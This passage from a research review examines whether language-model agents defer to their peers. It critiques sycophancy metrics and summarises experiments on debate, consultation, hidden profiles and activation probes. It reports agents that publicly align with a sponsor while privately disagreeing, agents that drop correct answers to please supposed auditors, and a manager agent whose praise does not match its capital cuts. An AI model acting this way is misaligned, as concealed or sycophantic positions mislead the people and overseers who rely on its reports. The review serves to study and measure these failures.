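An appendix gives a second version of the judge's instructions, for GPT-4o-mini, and the paper doesn't make clear which version produced the published ratios. The second version tells the judge to "be harsh" and says that most cooperative dialogues between language models tend to be sycophantic and should score between 3 and 5. A judge with these instructions will probably find little conflict whatever the agents write. Comparisons between conditions may still be valid, since the same instructions apply to all of them, but a low ratio on its own would be weak evidence that agents defer.

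### Receptiveness and capitulation

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) treats politeness and deference as separate properties. Conversational receptiveness is a term from social psychology for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Suppose a user likes a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model is receptive without deferring if it says it can see the poem's appeal but thinks the poem has important flaws. If it instead says "I like the poem", it has deferred, even though that sentence contains no deference marker.

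In their coding scheme, GPT-5.6 Luna scores a text from 0 to 4 on each of ten features. Five raise the receptiveness score: hedging, stating common ground, acknowledging the other person's perspective, phrasing things constructively, and inviting them to say more. The other five lower it: contradiction, belittling words such as "just", explicit disagreement, hostility, and confrontational questions. The instructions exclude cases that a phrase search would miscount. Telling someone they are completely right is capitulation, so it does not count as hedging or common ground. A soft contrast such as "another view is" does not count as explicit disagreement.

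The researchers set each feature's weight by fitting the scores to human ratings of receptiveness. Acknowledgement has a weight of +0.130 per point, hedging +0.107, explicit disagreement −0.084 and hostility −0.351. A point of disagreement therefore lowers the score much less than a point of hostility, and a point of acknowledgement more than offsets a point of disagreement.

Isley and colleagues tested whether existing measures of sycophancy penalise receptive language. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. All the comments told the poster that they were. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote them to be more receptive and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on four common indicators of "social sycophancy", such as validation and positivity. Counting agreeable phrases in agents' messages is likely to misclassify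 courteous critics as deferential in the same way.

They measured deference itself by having a model judge each dispute twice, once as told by the poster and once with the poster described as "Person A". Each dispute scored 1 if the poster's own version got the gentler verdict, 0 if the third-person version did, and ½ if the two verdicts were the same. The deference score is the average across disputes, so 0.5 means no deference on balance. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although they differed widely in how receptive they were.

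Politeness and deference can still rise together. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. At 0.56, the poster's own version got the gentler verdict 12 percentage points more often than the third-person version. Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model first wrote its answer normally and then revised only the wording, the scores were 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. It takes a comparison like this one to tell whether agreeable wording comes with deference. These figures come from advice to people and may not hold between agents.

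### What came before the agreement

A phrase count also loses the order of a conversation, which interaction process analysis preserves. Robert Bales developed this method for human groups in 1950. A coder labels each contribution by its function, such as asking for an opinion, giving one, agreeing or disagreeing, and can then examine which functions tend to follow others.

Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used this method to compare groups of language-model agents with human groups solving problems. When an agent asked its peers for opinions, they quickly agreed, and the group skipped the critical elaboration typical of human groups. The researchers call this pattern "affirmation-first". They suggest it resembles the ways human groups lose effectiveness, but without the interpersonal pressure. The abstract doesn't report a rate for the pattern, so the size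 of the difference is unclear.

Knowing what came before an agreement helps to interpret it. Praise for a plan is more worrying when the planner has just asked for criticism than when the group has already discussed the plan at length. Sometimes a word that looks like agreement only answers a question. For example, the coding instructions in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads* do not count "Yeah" as agreement when it answers a question such as "Did you guys finish?"

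### One turn coded five ways

Suppose an agent proposes to evaluate a tutoring programme by comparing pupils who volunteer for it with pupils who don't. A peer replies, "Building on your design, I can see why you want to use volunteers. However, they may be more motivated than other pupils, so the comparison can't show that the tutoring works. Let's assign pupils at random." The reply counts as critique because its objection is specific. The table shows how each scheme would probably code the reply. For interaction process analysis, it uses Bales's original categories.

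| Scheme | What determines the code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phrases | "Building on" in the first sentence | Deference |
| Polite consensus collapse | An explicit critique | The session has not collapsed |
| Constructive Conflict Ratio | A gap in the peer's reasoning | 7 or 8, so conflict |
| Receptiveness | Acknowledgement, a hedge and a constructive alternative | Receptive, with no verdict on deference |
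| Interaction process analysis | The function of each sentence | Agreement, disagreement, suggestion |

The phrase lists and the consensus criteria come from the same appendix, but the turn counts as deferential under the lists and as proof of dissent under the criteria. Small changes in wording would also alter the result from the lists. If the agent joined its first two sentences with a semicolon, the opening would contain a marker from each list. If it left out the first sentence, the turn would begin with "However" and count as pushback, even though the objection would be the same.

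Suppose the judge rates the turn's receptiveness and gives it 1 for hedging, 2 for acknowledgement, 2 for constructive framing (weight +0.042) and 1 for contradiction (weight −0.103). The turn would score 0.107 + 0.260 + 0.084 − 0.103 = 0.35 higher than a text with none of the ten features. To find out whether the agent deferred, one would have to show it the same design without attributing it to a peer and see whether its objection became stronger.

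### Checks against human readers

*Diversity Collapse* reports no human check of its phrase lists, consensus criteria or conflict scores. Five PhD students compared the diversity of sets of proposals, and their majority judgement matched the Vendi score in 87% of cases. This supports the finding about how varied the proposals were, but not the explanation that agents were deferring.

Isley and colleagues tested their receptiveness score on 2,860 texts that people had already rated. On texts held out from the fitting, the score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.34 for established word-counting software. Even so, the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. They also found that, in pilot tests, the judges for social sycophancy sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the poster. A judge reading a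 conversation among three agents could similarly mistake agreement with one peer for deference to another.

The abstract by Knop and colleagues doesn't mention whether people checked the codes. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports a more direct check on messages between agents. Its codebook marks a message as agreement only if it names another agent and contains an expression of agreement. A person coded 609 messages independently of the models. Agreement between the person and Gemini averaged κ = 0.755 across the five codes used in the main analysis, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the codebook has no code for disagreement, so it can't provide a critique rate.

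A human check of the phrase lists would matter most for the pushback figure, because the lists could easily miss more objections than they find. If readers found a real objection in 5% of the sessions that the lists mark as having none, the true rate would be at least five times the reported one. At that 5% rate, a small check of 40 such sessions would have a 13% chance of finding no objections.

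## Do agents criticise less in a group than alone?

An agent that rarely objects in a group may not be deferring to its peers, because it might object just as rarely alone. Suppose an agent working with three peers reads a plan with ten planted errors and objects to two of the errors. If the same model finds two errors when it reads the plan alone, its peers probably made no difference. If it finds seven alone, something about the group kept it from raising five more objections. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a solo baseline, which is the same model's performance on the same task with no messages from peers.

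### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison gives the agent the same text, instructions and number of attempts alone and in a group, and changes only the presence or content of its peers' messages. Groups usually differ from lone agents in other ways too, and those differences can change the results even when no agent defers to another.

For example, agents in a debate answer more than once, so their advantage over a single agent answering once may not come from discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. The group got 58.8% right when it debated and 61.0% when the copies revised their answers alone and then voted. One agent answering once got 25.6%.

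Peers' messages also lengthen the prompt, which may distract a model regardless of what they say. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, controlled for this in debates about political and social opinions by having agents read either a peer's argument or neutral filler of the same length. The agents then rated how far they still endorsed their own earlier position. In exchanges where two consecutive replies leaned towards disagreement, agents endorsed their earlier position less after the argument than after the filler, and the difference was larger for Qwen3.8-27B than for another model, Inkling. The extra length can't explain this difference, so the argument itself must have had some effect.

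Instructions are harder to hold constant, because a group prompt normally includes directions for handling other agents' messages. If agents are told to seek consensus in a group but to reflect carefully when alone, the prompts by themselves could explain a difference in criticism. Qian found that telling agents to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement they reported. Roles cause the same problem, since an agent playing a reviewer will probably criticise more than one playing a helpful colleague, whether alone or in a group.

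### Revising with and without peers

The main experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna comes close to a fair comparison. Ten copies of a model answer a problem and then revise their answers twice, and the most common final answer wins. The researchers vary what each agent reads before it revises:

- Debate: its own previous answer, plus the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
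- Self-correction: only its own previous answer.
- Noise: its own previous answer, plus reasoning from unrelated problems.

Each condition uses thirty model calls per problem, but debate uses 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction because agents read more. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three small models on GSM-Hard and on MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

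| Benchmark | Model | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

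Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The largest gap was 27.6 percentage points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard. In a third of its attempts, Ministral succeeded under self-correction but failed under debate, and in 96% of these at least one debating agent had started with the right answer. But accuracy also fell by 17 points when agents read unrelated reasoning, so much of the 27.6-point loss may come from having any extra text in the prompt.

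One of the paper's two measures of how agents respond to their peers is the vulnerability rate, the share of agents with a right answer in one round that have a wrong answer in the next. This is a harmful flip rate measured between rounds. It reached 70.0% for Ministral on GSM-Hard, but the paper's other figures imply that only about a fifth of the Ministral agents were right before the last round, so roughly 13% of all answers went from right to wrong. For Qwen on the same benchmark, the rate was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% under self-correction and 7.1% with noise, so peers made almost no difference.

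The other measure is the modal sycophancy rate, which Bertalanič and Fortuna define as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. The highest rate was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard.

In practice, the measure seems to count every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including those that held it all along. The paper's appendices define it this way for some additional experiments. The noise condition also suggests this, because when the "peers" were answering unrelated four-option questions, the rate was about 25%, as expected by chance. In the 85.5% case, an average of 87.2% of agents already shared the most common answer before they read anything, so a group in which nobody changed an answer could score about as high.

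A better sign of peer influence is how much more agents agree after debate than after revising alone. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the share of agents holding the most common answer was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction. For Llama on GSM-Hard, it was 67.6% and 46.5%. Debate increased agreement among these agents but did not make them more accurate. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, however, debate lowered agreement from 55.2% to 42.3%. What its agents read seems to have confused them more than it drew them to a majority.

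Smaller experiments in the same paper gave mixed results. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate was again worse than self-correction on GSM-Hard (58.6% against 63.0%). On the same benchmark, a mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents did better in debate (62.0% against 50.0%), but it did worse on MMLU-Hard. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 87% without, but this test used only 100 questions.

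None of this directly shows whether agents criticised each other less. The revision prompt for MMLU-Hard includes an instruction to note any disagreements, so the agents' written reasoning could be used to measure how often they criticise each other, but the published results are about their answers.

### Agreement after a consultation

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agreement among agents is still informative after they consult each other. Three agents with different specialist roles analysed a medical question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses in a short report, and each agent read it and voted again before a final call chose the answer. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the US medical licensing exam and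 a Vietnamese benchmark.

Consultation made agents unanimous more often for every model and benchmark, and made their unanimous answers less accurate. For Qwen on the US questions, unanimity rose from 81.2% to 96.8%, while the accuracy of unanimous answers fell from 89.9% to 84.5%. This matters because a clinic might have a doctor review only the questions on which agents disagree.

The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well disagreement identifies errors. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The AUROC was 62–69% for votes before consultation and 54–57% for votes after it.

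Lone dissenters seem to have caused most of the loss. When two agents agreed and one differed, the dissenter switched to the majority answer in 59–72% of cases if its own answer was right, and in 63–78% if it was wrong. The researchers then simulated the second vote. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC fell to 54–57%, as in the real data. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed at 61–68%, even though just as many votes became unanimous. So agreement would have remained informative if agents had been better at judging when to switch.

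However, the study has no condition in which agents reconsider alone, so we don't know how many dissenters would have switched anyway. A lone dissenter may be a copy of the model that happened to give an unusual answer. If the model gives the majority answer two-thirds of the time on such questions, a dissenter that answered again from scratch would switch about two-thirds of the time, which is close to the observed rate. But if all three agents answered from scratch, they would be unanimous no more often than before, so the report probably did influence them. Even this is uncertain, because revising alone can also increase agreement. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, it raised the share of Qwen agents holding the most common answer on GSM-Hard from 58.4% to 73.0%.

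A vote among five separate answers from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than consultation on the US questions, although consultation used nine model calls. There was no clear difference on the Vietnamese questions. Consultation had the agents look at each question a second time, but in every case the final answer was about as accurate as their majority vote beforehand.

### Facts that only one agent knows

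In a hidden profile, the group needs someone to challenge the apparent consensus. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. They all know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows a different reason to prefer candidate B. If they discuss only the strengths they all know, they will choose A. An agent that shares its private reason raises an objection that no other agent could.

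Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed hiring, investment or property decisions and then voted between two options. In 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 and 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

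The lower scores are well below 50% partly because a majority of four requires three votes. If each agent voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes with probability 5/16, or 31%. The weaker groups therefore did about as well as random voters or worse, on decisions that were easy for one fully informed agent.

The fully informed agent starts with more facts than any one member of the group, so it isn't strictly a solo baseline. The group can do worse than this agent because members don't mention their private facts, or because their peers hear those facts but give them too little weight. Giving a lone agent only the facts that came up in the group's discussion would separate these two failures. Suppose this agent chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 98% for an agent with every fact and 30% for the group. Unmentioned facts would then account for 38 percentage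 points of the gap between the fully informed agent and the group, and the group's handling of the facts it heard would account for the other 30.

More scepticism wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic notes that agents usually can't check a private fact that another agent reports, so they have to trust that agent. A group does well at this task when members are willing to contradict the consensus and their peers are willing to believe them.

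### Language in discussion and alone

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, judged moral dilemmas either alone or in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. Groups were more willing than lone agents to accept directly harming one person to benefit others.

Agents in discussion used fewer hedges and negations than agents reflecting alone, and also fewer words that signal reasoning or positive emotion. Greater politeness alone doesn't explain this well, because it should reduce negations but increase hedges and warm language. The researchers suggest that discussion was "more impoverished" than solo reasoning. Perhaps agents argued less once a peer had taken a position, and so had less to qualify or deny. Or they may have avoided repeating arguments already in the conversation, which would be harmless.

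Agents seemed to criticise less in groups than alone, according to a program that labels emotions in text. It labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as approval, while disapproval fell from 4% to 1%. But the groups were also more accepting of the actions in the dilemmas, so some of this approval was probably for those actions and not for other agents.

The instructions also differed. Agents in groups had to build on the conversation and work towards a shared judgement, so they might have sounded more approving even if their peers had little influence on what they thought. Researchers could separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of peers by having a lone agent read a fixed set of arguments under the same instructions.

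### Criticism from a separate reviewer

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested whether criticism improves solutions to problems that a program can score. In one arrangement, one agent writes a solution, a second lists its weaknesses and a third revises it, for two rounds. The second agent's prompt requires it to criticise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents volunteer criticism.

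Two of the tasks have strict rules. In one, agents fill a knapsack with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. In the other, they choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced. The researchers ran each task 15 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best of eight independent attempts never satisfied the rules of either task. With a reviewer, the solution satisfied the rules in 47% of knapsack runs and 73% of number runs.

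Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own work, is a fairer baseline. It succeeded in 13% of knapsack runs and 7% of number runs. Runs with a reviewer clearly did better on the number task, with 11 successes against 1 for self-refinement. On the knapsack task they had 7 against 2, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11, Fisher's exact test). The reviewer was also Gemini, but with separate instructions, so any advantage may come from those instructions or from seeing the solution afresh rather than from having a different critic.

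On two optimisation tasks without such rules, the first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs, or 57%. *The Interaction Tax* calls these tasks open-ended in its conference abstract, but they are mathematical problems with exact scores, and the full paper warns that its results may not apply to open-ended writing or planning. The 57% doesn't measure how much worse the solutions became. On one task, the average score after the first round improved from 0.699 to 0.504, where lower is better. On the other, it hardly changed, from 2.290 to 2.297.

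Criticism made no solution worse in the first round of the two rule-bound tasks. This is weak evidence that criticism is harmless, because almost all of the initial solutions probably broke the rules already and had little room to get worse.

Ann and colleagues argue that criticism helps when a fault is easy to find and repair. An overweight knapsack is easy to fix by removing an item, while finding three evenly spaced numbers requires checking many combinations. In debates between different models, 10 of 10 knapsack solutions were valid but none of 10 number solutions were. Debates between copies of one model showed the opposite pattern, with 2 valid knapsack solutions and 6 valid number solutions. The Gemini reviewer was also more successful on the number task, where faults are supposedly harder to find. So the explanation may be right for mixed teams, but it doesn't fit all of the paper's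 results.

*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment on criticism of real documents. For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics, the paper's own authors ranked three AI reports by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win.

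The paper authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.57 places above one debate tool and 0.66 above the other. If every author ranked all three reports, the average ranks were about 1.6, 2.2 and 2.3. The debate tool that came second used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its lower rank.

This is good evidence that these tools did not make feedback more useful, but it doesn't show whether agents in a debate raise fewer objections. All the reports had the same length and template, which stops authors from simply preferring a longer report, but a tool that found twenty faults might have room to explain only five. An author may also prefer a report with one important objection to one with ten correct but minor objections.

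Using an AI judge to count useful objections would introduce another problem, because AI judges may not value the same reports that authors do. Havranek and Irsova found that Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have ranked one of the debate tools first. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last.

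### Counting objections directly

None of these experiments compares how many objections agents raise to the same flawed text alone and in a group. The debate and medical studies, like the hidden-profile experiment, infer deference from answers or votes. *Many LLMs* counts words by category, *The Interaction Tax* scores the revised solutions, and the study of research feedback ranks whole critiques.

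An experiment with software comes closer, because each flaw an agent reports is a specific criticism of the code. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million.

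But the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. Within the core code, the group had roughly 5 findings per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. So working in a group doesn't seem to have made these agents worse at finding faults. However, the code came from outside the group, so agents could criticise it without contradicting a peer. The published figures also don't show how often agents rejected each other's findings.

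A direct test could use a plan with ten planted errors and a corrected version of the same plan, to measure false objections. The same model would review each version under four conditions: alone, with unrelated messages, with peers' messages that describe the plan neutrally, and with peers' messages that praise it. The messages would be equal in length, and the instructions and number of calls would stay the same. Suppose the model objected to six errors alone, five with unrelated messages, five with neutral messages and two with praise. The extra text would then have reduced the objections by one, and the praise by a further three. Asking the model afterwards to list the plan's errors privately would help to show whether it had missed those three errors or had noticed them and kept quiet.

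## Does agreeable language mean an agent has changed its mind?

An agent that tells a peer "Good point, I'll use your figure" may not have accepted the figure. Take a peer that reports a 12% rise in revenue when the ledger supports only 4%. The agent's response can leave four records:

- Public message: what it tells its peers, such as "Great, I'll use 12%."
- Written reasoning: the working it writes before answering, which may arrive at 4%.
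- Private answer: the figure it gives when a researcher asks separately and no peer can see the reply.
- Action: the figure it puts in the summary.

These records can disagree. An agent might thank its peer for the 12% and then write 4% in the summary, or object to the 12% and then write it anyway. Only the second case misleads readers of the summary. None of the four records directly shows what the agent "really" thinks, since the model produces each one in response to a particular prompt. For example, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) separates agents' public talk from a monologue that only the researcher sees, but the prompt requests the monologue too.

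### Public agreement without private agreement

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' public and private positions differ. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent stated its position once off the record, on the understanding that the other agent would never see it, and once in public. The agent based both statements on the conversation so far, but only the public one was added to it.

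The agents' roles inclined them to opposite sides. In some runs, the researchers also gave the first agent a reason to please the second, such as an obligation to a sponsor. The first agent's public and private positions differed in 2.8% of turns without this pressure and 39.9% with it. Extra context that supported the agent's own side had no such effect. In the promotion scenario, one agent said privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still considered the evidence for promotion insufficient.

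Under pressure, agents' public and private positions differed in 9% of turns for Claude Opus 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low figure doesn't show that an agent kept its view, because an agent that gives in both publicly and privately has no gap either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a gap in 31% of turns when the pressure came from past events and in none when it came from future events. The lack of a gap in the second case could mean that it resisted completely or gave in completely.

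Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that off-the-record answers do not give direct access to a model's beliefs. The prompts describe situations in which many people would be more candid in private, so the agents may have been playing the roles they were given. A coding agent that reviews a peer's patch usually has no sponsor to please, so its public and private views may differ much less often.

### Private agreement without public agreement

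*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) examines whether most of a group can dissent privately while conforming publicly. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for sixteen rounds, while up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other agents for their answers. They tested six models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

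When three agents asserted the false answer, the others gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent privately gave the false answer, its public message endorsed that answer 34% of the time, ignored it 37%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. In one discussion, an agent called Grace privately gave the false answer that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies. In the chat, she only asked why so many others had come across Amsterdam, the right answer. Someone reading the chat would probably think Grace was undecided.

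The gap between the agents' private answers and public messages doesn't show that they were hiding their views. The chat didn't require them to state an answer, and an agent that accepts a claim has little reason to repeat it when three others are already repeating it every round. Agents have more reason to speak when they disagree, and those with the right private answer rejected the false claim in 62% of their turns. The measured gap may also be larger than the real one, because a language model classified the public messages and could have missed implicit endorsements.

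The private question asked agents to draw on their knowledge and the discussion, so some may have been summarising the discussion. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked the same agents again, this time for their own view. The agents kept 86% of their false answers, and the share holding the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Most of these agents therefore seem to have accepted the claim, as far as a private answer can show. But the experiment doesn't show that they accepted it because their peers held it. Repetition may also explain the result, since Hu and Qu found that repeated text with no speaker can be just as persuasive.

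The two experiments probably had different results because they applied different kinds of pressure. A sponsor's preference gives an agent a reason to appear to agree, but no evidence about whether an employee deserves promotion. A repeated factual claim looks like evidence, and agents gain nothing by saying they believe it.

Agreeable language predicted later changes in private answers. Among agents that had the right answer and spoke first in a round, 28% of those that publicly endorsed the false answer held it after the round, compared with 2% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the false answer may have helped persuade them, or they may already have been less sure of the right one.

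### Agreement inside the model

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, looked for signs of agreement in models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Two copies of the same model (Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-4-12B) with opposing personas discussed a subjective choice for ten rounds and ended each turn by choosing A or B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a model was agreeing with its partner, and used its score to measure internal agreement.

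In single conversations, the score was too noisy to show whether an agent had changed its mind, because it reversed direction at more than half of the turns on average. Agents' stated choices could also be unstable. Ministral agents changed theirs about 2.5 times per conversation, compared with 0.3 times for Gemma agents.

Simhi and colleagues pooled many conversations and found that after an agent switched to its partner's choice, its scores still differed from those in conversations where the pair had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three turns. They conclude that agents express agreement before their internal representations fully reflect it.

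That interpretation is reasonable, but an agent that has just switched, unlike one that agreed from the start, can still read its own earlier arguments for the other choice. The score may partly reflect that earlier disagreement, which would matter less as more agreeable turns followed. Researchers could test this by giving an agent that had always agreed a made-up history of disagreement and checking whether its score changed in the same way.

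The researchers also found that Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases in the three turns after a switch, and suggest that the models may have been less certain. However, their list of hedges includes "I concede", "convinced me" and "change my position". Models use these phrases to announce a change of mind, so we would expect them to be common just after a switch.

### The right evidence and the wrong answer

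An agent's written reasoning may not show whether its judgement has changed. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked models to follow three linked facts through system logs to find an ID. Every prompt also suggested a wrong ID. Some prompts added that two or more named models would audit the answer and had already agreed on the wrong ID, but these auditors existed only in the prompt.

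The researchers placed this task among texts from existing benchmarks but didn't ask the models to do the benchmarks' own tasks. With texts from SWE-bench, a set of software problems, GPT-5.4 was always right when the prompt mentioned no auditors. Its accuracy was 97% with one auditor that had endorsed nothing and 23% with two that had supposedly agreed on the wrong ID. The validity score for its written reasoning fell much less, from 0.99 with no auditors to 0.68 with two. Shehata and Li interpret the gap between 0.68 and 0.23 as evidence that the model worked out the right answer and then discarded it to please the auditors.

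The validity score can't establish this on its own. A judge model rated each piece of reasoning from 1 (no log evidence cited) to 5 (all three facts cited), and the researchers divided the rating by five. Reasoning that cites nothing scores 0.2, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of the reasoning reached the right ID. Even if every correct response were rated 5, the incorrect ones must have averaged about 2.9. Many wrong answers therefore came with some of the right evidence, but a model can cite two of the facts without reaching the right ID. A better measure would count the trials in which the reasoning reaches the right ID but the final answer gives the wrong one.

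A low validity score is even harder to interpret. With texts from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, GPT-5.4 scored 0.21 when there were no auditors, although all its answers were right, evidently because it wrote out very little of its working. When two auditors had supposedly agreed, accuracy fell to 43% but the validity score was still 0.21, so the reasoning didn't show why the model had started to fail.

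The effect also depended on the model. With both sets of texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited all three facts and answered correctly however many auditors the prompt mentioned. The auditors' job was to correct errors, which gave them some authority, so GPT-5.4 might be less willing to follow ordinary peers.

### Praise and capital

In *The Bystander Effect*, the only action is the final answer. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) compared what an agent said with an action it took toward other agents. In its simulated trading firm, a founder puts pressure on a manager, who reviews two traders each round. All of them are copies of Llama-3.3-70B. In one version, the manager also divides a fixed amount of capital between the traders, writing the reviews and setting the shares in a single response. This tests whether agreeable phrases predict favourable actions, but it doesn't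 test deference between peers, because the manager has power over the traders.

The researchers scored the tone of each review with two lists of phrases. The praise list includes "well done", "excellent" and "keep it up", and the criticism list includes "unacceptable", "must improve" and "falling short". A review counts as positive if it matches only the praise list and negative if it matches only the criticism list. Any other review has no tone. Only 224 of the 1,080 reviews had both a tone and a change in the trader's capital:

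| Tone of review | Capital cut | Capital raised |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 66 | 129 |
| Criticism | 24 | 5 |

Tone and action tended to agree, despite the paper's title. They conflicted in 32% of these reviews, compared with the 43% expected if they were unrelated. But praise was a poor guide to whether a trader's capital would rise, because the manager praised almost everyone. Capital rose in 66% of the cases with praise and in 60% of all the cases in the table. The manager told one trader that its contribution "is appreciated" as its capital fell from 1.50 to 1.20. Criticism was rare but a better guide, since 24 of the 29 criticised traders lost capital.

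The number of phrases matching the lists had almost no correlation with the size of a change (0.04 for praise and 0.03 for criticism). The bigger problem is that 809 reviews contained no phrase from either list. Zhang and colleagues haven't checked the lists against human readers, who might have predicted the manager's actions much better from the full reviews.

The traders' private notes were slightly more useful. Before each round of trading, a trader wrote a note and then decided whether to share a market signal with its colleague. In 34 cases, withholding the signal cost the firm money. An inspector who checked the riskiest 5% of decisions would have caught about 13 of these cases with the notes and 10 without them. The notes helped mainly because traders stated their intention outright in them, in words such as "will not" and "not share". They didn't help predict the next round.

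### What would count as a measure of deference

Researchers need to compare the agent's responses to the same claim with and without a peer's name attached, whichever record they use. Each method also has its own requirements.

| Method | What it would also need to show |
|---|---|
| Agreeable phrases | Human readers take the phrases as acceptance, and private answers or actions change with them |
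| Gap between public and private positions | Which position moved from the agent's initial view, and that a small gap isn't complete surrender |
| Private answers | The agent answered differently before the discussion and is not just summarising it |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning reaches one answer and the same response gives the peer's, in a model that normally writes out its working |
| Activations | The score tracks acceptance in single conversations, and not just a history of disagreement |
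| Actions | The agent uses the peer's claim even though its own evidence points elsewhere |

Collecting several records from the same runs would be more informative than perfecting any one of them. Suppose an agent with access to the ledger writes the revenue summary 100 times after reading the 12% figure in an unsigned note, and 100 times after reading it in a peer's message. With the note, it endorses the figure publicly in 30 runs, gives it privately in 25 and uses it in the summary in 26. With the peer's message, the counts are 80, 28 and 70. Attributing the figure to a peer has then raised public agreement by 50 percentage points and use of the figure by 44, but private acceptance by only 3. The agent is mostly going along with a figure that it wouldn't give if asked privately, but most of its summaries are still wrong. If it had used the figure in only 28 summaries, its public agreement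 would have been little more than courtesy, although a peer that took that agreement at face value might still have stopped checking.

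## Do agents judge a peer's proposal as strictly as outside content?

If an agent objects to its peers' proposals less often than to the documents it reads, it may be judging its peers less strictly, or the proposals may contain fewer faults. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the agent identical text under different source labels, such as "a teammate wrote this plan" and "this plan comes from a website". They also need to test a sound and a flawed version of each text. The agent is equally strict with both sources if the label doesn't change how often it objects to either version.

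### Sensitivity and threshold

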